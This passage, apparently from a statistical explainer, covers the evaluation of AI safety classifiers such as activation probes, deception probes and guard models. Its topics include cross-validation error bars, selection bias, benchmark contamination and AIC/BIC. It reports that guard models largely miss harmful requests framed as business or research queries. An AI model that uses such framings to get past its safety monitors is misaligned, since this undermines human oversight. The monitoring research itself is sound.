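Informally, one run of cross-validation gives one average, and we can't estimate how much such averages vary from a single observation. Reshuffling the same 300 transcripts into new folds does not help, because the new average is not independent of the old one. The proof also covers leave-one-out cross-validation. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, γ could contribute about as much to the variance as σ² if the data contained outliers, even with 20 examples per parameter.

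Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the resulting errors. His field, brain imaging, has data sets about as small as those in AI safety. The median sample size was 89 across the 642 studies he compiled. He simulated two classes of points, separated so that a linear classifier was about 75% accurate. He compared the classifier's cross-validation score with its accuracy on 10,000 new points, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives his results in percentage points. Each error bar is meant to cover the middle 90% of errors.

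| Examples | Leave-one-out: usual error bar | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: usual error bar | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The random splits, which each held out 20% of the data, gave slightly better estimates than leave-one-out but much worse error bars, about a quarter of the right width. The usual formula counts the fifty splits as fifty separate measurements, although they all reuse the same few examples. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the simulation for AUC and also concluded that the error bars are often too optimistic.

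The actual widths in the table apply to a classifier that is right 75% of the time. At 97% accuracy, the binomial noise is about 40% as large, so the team's uncertainty with 300 transcripts would be smaller than ±5.9 points. The usual error bar could still be too short by a similar proportion.

One simulation by Bates and colleagues is more like the probe's case, because it has far more features than examples. They fitted a regularised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

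Their remedy uses additional fits to measure the error of cross-validation itself. It holds out one fold, runs ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compares the estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The average squared gap, minus the part due to the held-out fold's small size, shows how far cross-validation estimates typically are from the true error. In further runs of the same simulation, this reduced the miss rate from 28% to 13%, with intervals about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones. Holding out a fifth of the data for a single test gave intervals about 2.2 times as wide, so cross-validation is worth the added complexity when labels are scarce. But with ten folds and 200 repetitions, the published algorithm needs 20,000 fits, which is feasible for a logistic regression on stored activations but infeasible for most guard models.

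### Picking the best of 128 probes

So far the team has had only one design for its probe. In practice, teams try several layers of the language model, ways of combining tokens and strengths of regularisation, and they adjust the threshold. For a prompted judge, they try different wordings. If they pick the version that scores best and report its score on the same data, that score is too high on average.

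Suppose the language model has 32 layers and the team tries four regularisation strengths at each, making 128 probes. Suppose also that every probe has a true accuracy of 80% and that the team scores each on the same 100 transcripts. A single probe's score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the probes made their errors independently, the best of the 128 would score about 90% on average, 10 points above its true accuracy.

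Real probes from neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. An easy test set raises all their scores together, so it does not affect which probe scores highest. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 5 points, and the best probe would score about 85%.

Selection can't inflate a good classifier's score as much, but it can make that score perfect. If 128 independent probes are each 97% accurate, the chance that at least one gets all 100 transcripts right is 99.8%.

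Varoquaux ran a similar experiment on real brain scans from a study in which a person looked at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second session so that the scans should not predict them, which made the expected accuracy 50%. He then applied nearly 50 standard analysis pipelines, which differed in the classifier, the number of brain locations and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest was 57% with 6 sessions and 71% with 4. A researcher who tried all the pipelines on 4 sessions and published only the best result would have reported a false discovery.

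Research on deception probes involves the same kind of choice. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models, trying four regularisation strengths, and reported the best layer for each model. The AUCs were at least 0.998, but the position of the best layer was very uncertain. In the largest model, which has 62 layers, its 95% interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61. When many layers score almost perfectly, small chance differences in the data determine which one scores highest.

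The choice of layer may still matter on other data. Kumar tested the largest model's probe on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and slang. At layer 27, its mean AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34, again trained only on plain answers, averaged about 0.92 on the same styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer, but that may not fully explain it. A smaller model's mean also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91, between the same two experiments, and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model.

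### A margin that allows for selection

Hoeffding's bound can be extended to cover a choice between several classifiers. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. For one classifier, the chance that the true error exceeds the test error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For M classifiers, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that equal to δ gives a limit that holds for all M at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

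R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n))

With 100 test transcripts and δ = 5%, the margin is 12 points for one classifier and 20 points for 128. The margin grows slowly with M because M appears inside a logarithm. Even a million classifiers would raise it only to 29 points. To keep the 12-point margin while choosing among 128 probes, the team would need about 262 test transcripts.

The same correction works with exact binomial limits. If the team had scored 128 probes on its 100 test transcripts and kept the one with 3 errors, the upper limit on that probe's error rate would rise from 7.6% to 13.5%. The bound allows for any correlation between the probes, so it is often looser than necessary.

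M must count every version the team could have chosen, not just the ones in the final write-up, and the team must have fixed the list of versions before seeing any test scores.

### Cross-validation can be overfitted too

Cross-validating all 128 versions and reporting the best score does not solve the problem. Each score comes from transcripts that the probe was not trained on, but choosing the best version uses all the transcripts.

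Cawley and Talbot demonstrated this on 1,000 data sets of 64 points each, generated from a source where even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 12.4% of the time. On each data set they trained a classifier with several adjustable settings and tuned those settings step by step to minimise the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the data sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning. The true error fell at first but began to climb after 30 to 40 steps, because the tuning was then fitting accidents of the 64 points, just as ordinary training can. Selection therefore made the reported score too good and the chosen classifier worse.

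Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as being unbiased. They also found that overfitting during selection often had effects about as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A published ranking of two methods could therefore reflect how much tuning each one received.

The same bias arises when people select inputs before cross-validating. Suppose the team uses all 300 transcripts to pick the 20 activations, out of 4,096, that best separate harmful from harmless transcripts, and then cross-validates a probe on those 20. Even if the labels came from coin tosses, the probe would score well above 50%, because the selected activations already match the labels in every fold. As *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, cross-validation cannot measure the effect of a selection step that happens outside it.

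The solution is to repeat the selection inside every fold. This procedure is also known as nested cross-validation, although its purpose differs from that of the method that Bates and colleagues use to widen intervals. For the 128 probes it goes as follows:

1. Divide the 300 transcripts into ten outer folds of 30.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 270 transcripts into five inner folds of 54.
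3. Cross-validate each of the 128 versions on the inner folds.
4. Take the version with the best inner score, choose its threshold from the scores on held-out inner folds, and fit it on all 270 transcripts.
5. Score the resulting probe on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other nine outer folds and average the 300 outer scores.
7. To get a probe for deployment, carry out the selection and fitting once more on all 300 transcripts.

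This takes 7,051 fits. Different outer folds may select different layers. If they do, the data don't strongly favour any one layer. The averaged score describes the whole procedure, including the search through 128 versions, not the particular probe from step 7. Its error bars have the same problem as those of ordinary cross-validation.

Nested cross-validation works only if a computer can repeat every choice in each fold. If someone reads all 300 transcripts, notices what a prompted judge gets wrong and rewrites its prompt, they can't redo that rewrite in each fold as if they had never seen the held-out transcripts. Hand-written prompts therefore need test data that their writers have not read.

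### Many people using one benchmark

On public benchmarks, developers see earlier scores and design their next classifier in response, so nobody can list the candidates in advance. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much more than choosing the highest-scoring classifier from a fixed list.

As an extreme example, suppose 128 classifiers label 100 test transcripts by coin toss, and a developer sees each classifier's overall score but none of the correct labels. The best classifier will score about 63%. The developer can do better by reversing the outputs of every classifier that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 128. The vote will be right on about 82% of the same 100 transcripts, but on new transcripts it will still be no better than a coin toss.

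The 20-point margin for the 128 classifiers does not apply to the vote, because the vote is not one of them. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to choose which classifiers to reverse, and allowing for all of them raises the margin to 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout as a defence. In Varoquaux's description, it adds random noise to the reported error when the errors on the training and holdout data are very close, so that developers cannot exploit small accidental differences. How close they must be depends on the confidence interval of the measurement. Varoquaux admires the method but points out that it cannot make a small sample precise. With 100 examples, it would have to hide most of the differences that developers care about.

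Reuse is often less harmful than the voting example suggests. Researchers had compared models on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, for years when Recht and colleagues published a replication of it in 2019 and found that reuse had done less harm than many had feared. One possible reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much a developer can gain by picking the one that scored best by chance. ImageNet's test set is also far larger than a few hundred prompts, so chance affects its scores less.

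### Leaked prompts or harder prompts?

A benchmark can also lose its value through contamination, which happens when its prompts end up in a classifier's training data. The classifier may then memorize the right labels, making its test score partly a training score. Guard models are particularly at risk because their developers collect large amounts of text and need examples of attacks, which public benchmarks provide.

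Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 that he wrote for the study. Accuracy fell on the new prompts, in some cases dramatically:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
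| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best score on the public prompts and the largest drop, 57.2 points. Young suggests that contamination may be responsible but acknowledges that his data cannot prove it.

The gap in scores is too large for either chance or selection to explain. Young puts the margin of error with 145 new prompts at about 8 points, and picking the best of ten similar models on 1,300 prompts would inflate the chosen model's score by only about 1 point.

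The two sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public ones but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything could therefore score much higher on the public set just by letting harmless prompts through. This makes little difference for Qwen3Guard, since Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

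That leaves contamination and a change of source. The new prompts differ a lot from the public ones, many of which ask openly for something harmful, such as malware. Most of the new ones present the request as business or research. Young wrote the new prompts himself and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack he expected to succeed. Across all the models, the error rate was 96.8% on attacks framed as business requests, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

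Some of the new labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a company might well want its guard model to allow that. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model built to a different policy could still be marked wrong for following that policy.

The change of source probably accounts for much of the drop, since the new prompts are visibly harder and every model scored lower on them. Contamination could also explain a drop across all the models, since all the developers had access to the public data, and it may have added to Qwen3Guard's lead on the public prompts. Young's comparison cannot separate the two effects because his new prompts were both new to the models and of a different kind from the public ones.

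A third set of prompts, newly written with the same topics, directness and labelling rules as the public ones, would separate these explanations. A drop from the public prompts to the new ones would point to contamination or adaptive reuse, and a further drop to the disguised prompts would measure the effect of the change of source. The new set need not be large. If a model catches 90% of the roughly 800 harmful public prompts, about 140 new harmful ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%.

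## What do AIC and BIC estimate, and when are they right?

Information criteria calculate the expected optimism from a formula and add it to the training loss, so comparing several models takes only one fit of each. Cross-validation, by contrast, measures optimism by refitting a classifier many times, and a separate test set avoids optimism but leaves less data for training. The two best-known criteria are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), published by Hirotugu Akaike in 1973, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), published by Gideon Schwarz in 1978. Both measure complexity by counting parameters. If these criteria worked for probes, the team could rank its versions and still train on every transcript.

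### From training loss to AIC

Both criteria start from the likelihood L, which is the probability that a model gives to the training labels. For a classifier, L is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels. Its negative logarithm, −log L, is therefore the sum of the log-losses, and minimising log-loss is the same as maximising likelihood. Statisticians call −2 log L the deviance. (All logarithms here are natural.)

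Let θ stand for the model's k parameters. The fitted values θ̂ minimise the average log-loss R̂(θ) on the n training examples. The best values θ* minimise the expected log-loss R(θ) on new examples, and nobody knows them. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, splits the optimism into three parts, which in this notation are

R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂) = [R(θ̂) − R(θ*)] + [R(θ*) − R̂(θ*)] + [R̂(θ*) − R̂(θ̂)]

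The middle bracket averages zero because θ* does not depend on the training sample. The first bracket is how much worse θ̂ predicts new examples than θ* does. The last bracket is how much better θ̂ fits the training data than θ* does, because the fitting procedure chose θ̂ to do well on that data.

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss function has the shape of a bowl, so a second-order expansion gives

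R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ*, or its curvature. With enough data, the training loss forms a bowl with almost the same curvature, centred on θ̂ instead of θ*. The last bracket is then about the same size as the first, and the two add up to (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*).

It remains to work out how far θ̂ typically is from θ*. At θ*, the slope of the log-loss averages zero over the whole source but varies from one example to the next. Let C be the covariance matrix of that slope. The average slope ḡ over n examples then has covariance C/n, and it moves the bottom of the bowl by −H⁻¹ḡ. Substituting this, as Lin does in *Asymptotic Theory and AIC*, gives

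expected optimism ≈ E[ḡᵀ H⁻¹ ḡ] = trace(H⁻¹C) / n

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is correct, meaning that at θ* it gives the true probability of every label, then C equals H. In logistic regression, for example, C averages (y − p)²xxᵀ and H averages p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and these are equal because (y − p)² has mean p(1 − p) when p is the true probability. When C equals H, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix, whose trace is k, so the expected optimism is k/n.

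We can check the result with a one-parameter model that gives every transcript the same probability p̂, the share of harmful transcripts in the training data. If the true share is p, the model's optimism is exactly (p̂ − p) · ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). When p is one half, the logarithm is close to 4(p̂ − p) and the variance of p̂ is 1/(4n), so the average optimism is about 1/n.

Adding k/n to the average training loss and multiplying by 2n gives

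AIC = 2k − 2 log L

The model with the lowest AIC has the lowest estimated log-loss on new examples. The factor of 2 is a convention and does not affect the ranking.

### What the derivation assumes

Each step of the argument needs something to be true of the model or the data:

- Training finds the maximum of the likelihood. Regularisation or stopping early leaves the parameters somewhere else.
- The best parameters are unique and H is invertible. If two features are copies of each other, weight can move between them without changing any prediction, and H⁻¹ does not exist.
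- There are many more examples than parameters. Otherwise θ̂ may lie too far from θ* for the bowl to be a good approximation.
- The model is nearly correct, so that C is close to H.
- New examples come from the same source as the training data.

Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, drops the assumption of a correct model by keeping the trace:

TIC = 2 · trace(H⁻¹C) − 2 log L

H and C are unknown, so the usual method estimates both from the training data at θ̂. Kitagawa tested this method by fitting a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values. The table gives the total optimism over all n examples, which AIC takes to be the number of parameters, k = 2.

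| Examples | Actual optimism | AIC's value | Takeuchi's trace, estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.87 | 2 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 400 | 3.52 | 2 | 3.40 |
| 1,600 | 3.50 | 2 | 3.47 |

AIC stays too low however much data there is. Takeuchi's version is better throughout but needs a few hundred examples to get close, even with only two parameters. The trace depends here on the fourth power of the deviations from the mean, which small samples estimate badly. When the data really were normal, the estimated trace at 25 examples was 1.88, slightly worse than AIC's 2, because the actual optimism was 2.27. (Later work tried Takeuchi's criterion on neural networks, where H and C are far larger.)

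The other common correction deals with small samples. Soch (2022), in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*, gives the formula that Hurvich and Tsai published in 1989:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

For Kitagawa's normal data, AICc estimates the optimism as 2n/(n − 3), which is 2.27 for 25 examples and matches his simulation. The estimate is also 2.27 for the Laplace data, where the actual optimism was 3.87, because AICc corrects for sample size but not for a wrong model.

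According to *Correcting the corrected AIC*, the derivation of AICc assumes that the distributions are normal, that the candidates include the true model, and that the training and validation data have the same inputs. A classifier's labels are not normally distributed, and a deployed classifier receives new inputs, so AICc is a rough guide for logistic regression. Lecture notes from the University of Northern British Columbia recommend it whenever there are fewer than 40 examples per parameter.

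### AIC as a shortcut for leave-one-out

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that if log-loss is the score, the result of leave-one-out cross-validation approaches AIC as the sample grows:

2 · (sum of the leave-one-out log-losses) ≈ 2k − 2 log L

Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's log-loss. Removing that example moves the fitted parameters by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, which raises its loss by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. Over all n examples, these increases sum to about trace(H⁻¹C), the same quantity as before.

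Stone's conditions are close to those for AIC. Stone assumes a maximum-likelihood fit, a unique optimum whether or not an example is left out, invertible curvature, a random sample from one source and a true model. Without a true model, the trace does not reduce to k, and leave-one-out matches Takeuchi's criterion instead. Stone described his argument as heuristic.

Leave-one-out cross-validation requires far fewer assumptions than its equivalence with AIC does. It still works, for example, if the model is wrong or the fit uses regularisation. For a small model, where 200 fits take seconds, a team can calculate both AIC and the leave-one-out estimate. A large gap between them suggests that one of AIC's conditions has failed.

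### BIC and the most probable model

Schwarz was after something else. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, assumed that one of the candidate models is true and looked for the one with the highest probability given the data. If all the candidates are equally probable beforehand, that is the model with the highest evidence, which is its likelihood averaged over a prior distribution q(θ) for the parameters:

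evidence = ∫ L(θ) q(θ) dθ

With one parameter, the likelihood is high only within a range of about 1/√n around θ̂. A prior spread over a range of about 1 puts roughly 1/√n of its weight there, so the evidence is about L(θ̂)/√n. With k parameters the factor becomes n^(−k/2). The same bowl-shaped approximation as before makes this precise:

log evidence ≈ log L(θ̂) − (k/2) · log n + remainder

The remainder contains the prior and the curvature, and it stays bounded as n grows. Dropping it and multiplying by −2 gives

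BIC = k · log n − 2 log L

Schwarz proved the result for a standard family of distributions in which the candidates are linear restrictions of one larger model. The choice of prior doesn't matter in the limit. But the remainder includes a term proportional to k in the simplest case of his proof, so dropping the remainder is safe only if n is large and k is not.

AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter and BIC's is the log of the number of examples, so BIC's is larger once there are 8 or more examples and reaches 5.3 with 200. Suppose a team considers adding one feature that has no relation to harm. Stone notes that the resulting fall in deviance follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Using AIC, the team would add the useless feature about 16% of the time, at any sample size. Using BIC, they would add it 2% of the time with 200 examples and less often with more, but they would also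 reject more features that help a little.

AIC and BIC have different goals. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, argue that the choice between them is not a dispute between Bayesians and other statisticians, since AIC has a Bayesian justification and BIC has a non-Bayesian derivation. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the difference by saying that BIC finds the true model in the limit if that model is among the candidates, while AIC selects well for prediction if it is not. No one expects a logistic regression to be the true account of what makes a transcript harmful, so AIC's goal is more relevant for a safety classifier.

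### Three hand-made features

AIC is sound for some safety classifiers. Suppose the team ignores the activations and describes each of its 200 training transcripts by three features: whether the agent opened a password file, whether it deleted logs, and how many of its commands failed. A logistic regression on these features has k = 4 parameters, counting the constant. The team also fits one model with only the password feature and another with all three features plus transcript length. The whole example is invented, including the deviances below.

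| Model | k | Deviance | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping (probability ½ for everything) | 0 | 277.3 | 277.3 | 277.3 | 277.3 |
| Password file | 2 | 212.0 | 216.0 | 216.1 | 222.6 |
| Three features | 4 | 180.0 | 188.0 | 188.2 | 201.2 |
| Three features and length | 5 | 177.0 | 187.0 | 187.3 | 203.5 |

The conditions hold reasonably well here. The three-feature model has 50 examples per parameter, and its features are not copies of one another. The classes overlap, so the likelihood has a maximum at finite weights. If some combination of features separated the classes perfectly, larger weights would always fit better. AICc barely differs from AIC, which also suggests that the sample is large enough.

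All the criteria rank the three features well above the password feature alone. They differ on whether to include length, which lowers the deviance by 3.0. A useless feature would lower it by at least that much about 8% of the time, so the evidence for length is inconclusive, and the team could reasonably leave it out.

For the three-feature model, the average training log-loss is 180/400 = 0.45. AIC adds 4/200 = 0.02, which gives an estimate of 0.47 for new transcripts. Gao and Jojic's simulations support this kind of correction for logistic regression. Gao and Jojic fitted models with 2 to 10 features to 100 examples in four classes. The gap between test and training deviance rose linearly with their measure of complexity, which was very close to the parameter count.

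The parameter count k must reflect everything the team fitted to the labels. If the team had selected its three features from several hundred because they matched the labels best, k would still be 4 and would not account for that selection. LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, analysed a similar case, in which fitting the model means selecting one of several quantities and estimating its mean. AIC counts one parameter, but if the true mean is near zero, the actual optimism is much larger than that count implies, and it grows with the number of quantities to select from.

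### Log-loss is not accuracy

Two classifiers with the same expected log-loss can have different accuracies. One that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.625 has a log-loss of 0.47 and makes no mistakes. Another that always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99, and is wrong 10% of the time, has the same log-loss. On balanced data, the second classifier's false positive rate could be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on which transcripts it gets wrong.

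The optimism of log-loss also doesn't carry over to the error rate. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, derived a separate correction for the error rate of a logistic regression. It depends on how much each training label affects the model's prediction for that example, which varies between data sets even if k and n stay the same. Efron applied it to a football player's 100 field-goal attempts, using a two-parameter model that predicted success from distance. The model misclassified about 31% of the kicks it was fitted to, and the estimated optimism was 1.2 percentage points. When fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, it misclassified about 40%, and the estimated optimism was 6.6 points.

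Even a correct formula gives the average optimism, not the optimism of the data set in hand. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 observations each. His correction was close to the true average of 8.8 percentage points, but its correlation with the actual optimism across data sets was −0.84, so it tended to be smallest where the optimism was largest. AIC's penalty for a given model is the same for every data set, so it cannot identify a data set with unusually high optimism either.

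This is also why AIC comes without a confidence interval. The middle bracket in the derivation averages zero, but in any one sample it can be larger than the correction. If the log-losses of individual transcripts have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 200 transcripts has a standard deviation of 0.035, while the correction is 0.02. Models fitted to the same transcripts share most of this error, so it cancels when the team subtracts one AIC from another, much as in Miller's paired comparisons.

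AIC values from different data sets share no such error, and the deviance grows with the number of examples. McLaughlin's *Appropriate Model Selection* therefore lists comparing AIC across data sets as a mistake. If a vendor reported its classifier's AIC on its own prompts, the team could not use that value to compare the classifier with the probe.

### AIC for the 4,097-parameter probe

The probe has 4,097 parameters and is trained on 200 transcripts. Coin-flipping has no parameters and gives every label a probability of one half, so its deviance is 2 · 200 · ln 2, or about 277. In the table, we assume that the probe achieves a deviance of 0, the best possible.

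| | Coin-flipping | Probe with a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deviance | 277 | 0 |
| AIC | 277 | 8,194 |
| BIC | 277 | 21,707 |
| AICc | 277 | −420 |

AIC ranks the probe far below coin-flipping, and no set of 200 training examples could have changed that. Coin-flipping has a deviance of about 277 on 200 examples, and AIC's penalty is twice the number of parameters, so any model with more than 138 parameters ranks below coin-flipping even if it fits the data perfectly. For BIC the limit is 52 parameters. Llama Guard has seven billion parameters and about 10,500 training examples, so its AIC penalty is 14 billion, while coin-flipping's deviance on those examples is about 14,600.

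AICc leads to the opposite conclusion, with no better justification. Its denominator, n − k − 1, is −3,898, so the correction is about −8,614, which makes the total penalty negative. The result implies a negative log-loss on new transcripts, which is impossible.

The test on the other 100 transcripts shows that AIC is far off here. The probe classified 97 of them correctly, and the probability of doing at least that well by flipping a coin is below 1 in 10²⁴. AIC's penalty implies an average log-loss of at least 20.5 on new transcripts. For the test set to match that, the probe's three mistakes would need an average log-loss of about 680 if the other 97 transcripts added almost nothing to the total.

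The derivation fails at several points. Each transcript can add curvature in only one direction, so the training loss has zero curvature in at least 3,897 of the 4,097 directions. Changing the weights along those directions does not affect the fit, so there is no unique θ̂ to expand around. If the probe separates the two classes perfectly, the likelihood has no maximum, and the weights depend on the regularisation or on when training stops. The parameter count does not explain why a model can still predict well under these conditions, which is a question about large models in general.

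AIC cannot help the team choose among its 128 versions either. They all have 4,097 parameters, so they all get the same penalty and AIC would rank them by training loss alone. At any given layer, the version with the weakest regularisation would rank first, whether or not it predicts better.

The team could still use AIC if it took the probe's direction from other data. Anthropic's defection probes, for example, took their direction from two texts and no labelled transcripts. The team would project its 200 transcripts onto such a direction and fit only a slope and a constant, giving k = 2 and 100 examples per parameter. It could then use AIC to compare this model with the one based on three hand-made features. If the team tried a direction from each of 32 layers and kept the best, that would be another choice not included in k.

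## Why does the number of parameters not tell how much a large model overfits?

The probe has about twenty parameters for every training transcript, yet it classified 97 of 100 new transcripts correctly. A high parameter count can make a good training score uninformative, but it doesn't prove that the model will do badly on new examples, because that also depends on the data and on how the team trains the model.

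### What a perfect training score is worth

There are 2^p ways to label p points as harmful or harmless. A linear classifier can reproduce a labelling if some flat surface (a hyperplane) separates the harmful points from the harmless ones. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the number of labellings for which such a surface exists. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, where N is the number of dimensions. Exact copies of a transcript violate this condition, but near copies usually satisfy it.

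Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points can also pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number S of separable labellings satisfies

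S(p + 1, N) = S(p, N) + S(p, N − 1)

Repeating this step leads to

S(p, N) = 2 · Σ C(p − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

where C(p − 1, i) is again the number of ways to pick i items out of p − 1. For 200 transcripts in 4,096 dimensions, the sum covers every possible i and comes to 2¹⁹⁹, so all 2²⁰⁰ labellings are separable. The probe could have fitted its training labels perfectly whatever they were.

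A linear classifier with 100 adjustable weights could fit exactly half of all labellings of 200 transcripts. This matches the capacity of two examples per weight that Cover (1964) derived in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. A linear classifier with 21 weights could fit fewer than one in 10³² of those labellings, so a perfect score would be strong evidence of a real pattern.

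Cover also called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that fit the training data put it in different classes. With no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So for any new transcript, some probe that fits all 200 training transcripts flags it and another does not. If the training labels were random, the team would need about 45,000 transcripts before fewer than a tenth of new ones were ambiguous. Cover notes that his analysis leaves out two things that could help in practice: examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes.

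A team can measure its pipeline's ability to memorise with a random-label control, which means shuffling the training labels, refitting the probe with the same settings and checking the training accuracy. If it is still perfect, the original training accuracy carried no information. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites Zhang and colleagues (2017) as showing that large neural networks with more parameters than examples also fit random labels easily.

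The control can also expose leaks. If the team shuffles all 300 labels before any other step and cross-validates the entire pipeline, the score should average about 50%. A consistently higher score means information about the held-out labels has leaked into training, as would happen if the team picked the best 20 activations using all the transcripts.

A variant of the control checks whether a probe has memorised prompts. The team gives all paraphrases of a seed prompt the same random label, trains the probe on some of the paraphrases and tests it on the rest. If the probe scores well, it has learned to recognise individual seeds, and it could do the same with the real labels.

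### Small weights and early stopping

AIC's derivation assumes a maximum-likelihood fit, but most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty can make memorising the training data much harder without changing the number of parameters, k.

To see why, let sᵢ be +1 for a harmful transcript and −1 for a harmless one, and ignore the probe's constant. Suppose the probe fits every label with some room to spare, so that sᵢ(w · xᵢ) is at least 1 for each transcript. Averaging over all n transcripts gives

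1 ≤ (1/n) · w · Σ sᵢxᵢ ≤ |w| · |Σ sᵢxᵢ| / n

If the labels are coin tosses, the terms in the sum largely cancel, and the sum has length about r√n, where r is the typical length of an activation vector. The weight vector must then be at least about √n/r long, which is about 14/r for n = 200 transcripts.

Now suppose there is a real pattern in which, along some direction, every harmful transcript lies at least r/2 to one side of zero and every harmless one at least r/2 to the other. A weight vector of length 2/r is enough to fit this pattern. With the usual penalty on squared length, the penalty for memorising coin tosses is about 50 times the penalty for learning the pattern, and this ratio does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 here.

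Stopping the training early has a similar effect. If gradient descent on a least-squares model starts at zero, then t steps of size η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηv)^t of the distance to the final fit along a direction in which the activations have variance v. When the fit is 99% complete along one direction, it is only about 4.5% complete along another with a hundredth of the variance. A probe stopped at that point has a weight for every low-variance direction but has barely used them.

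### Redundant parameters

Some models have parameters that no amount of data can pin down. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, start with a network that has a single hidden unit. With one input, its output is

f(x) = a · tanh(bx)

If a = 0, the output is zero for every x and b. The slope of f with respect to b, a · x · (1 − tanh²(bx)), is then also zero, so the loss has no curvature in the b direction and the matrix H in AIC's derivation has no inverse. A model is singular if different parameter values can give the same predictions in this way.

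This causes problems when someone uses AIC to choose a network's size. If the network has one hidden unit too many, the best setting for the extra unit is a = 0, where AIC's formula doesn't hold. Amari and colleagues credit Hagiwara and colleagues with first noticing the problem, in 1993, after using AIC to choose network sizes had given poor results.

Logistic regression doesn't have this defect. According to *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025), the curvature matrix of a one-input logistic model is invertible whenever the input varies, while that of a small neural network is not invertible for a wide range of parameters. The probe has thousands of flat directions because there are too few transcripts, and these directions would disappear with enough data, provided no activation is an exact combination of others. A guard model would keep its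 redundant parameters no matter how many labels the team collected.

One solution is to count only the parameter directions that change the predictions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet describes a model with ten parameters whose loss near the optimum is a sum of eight squares. The other two parameters can vary without changing the loss, so the model effectively has eight.

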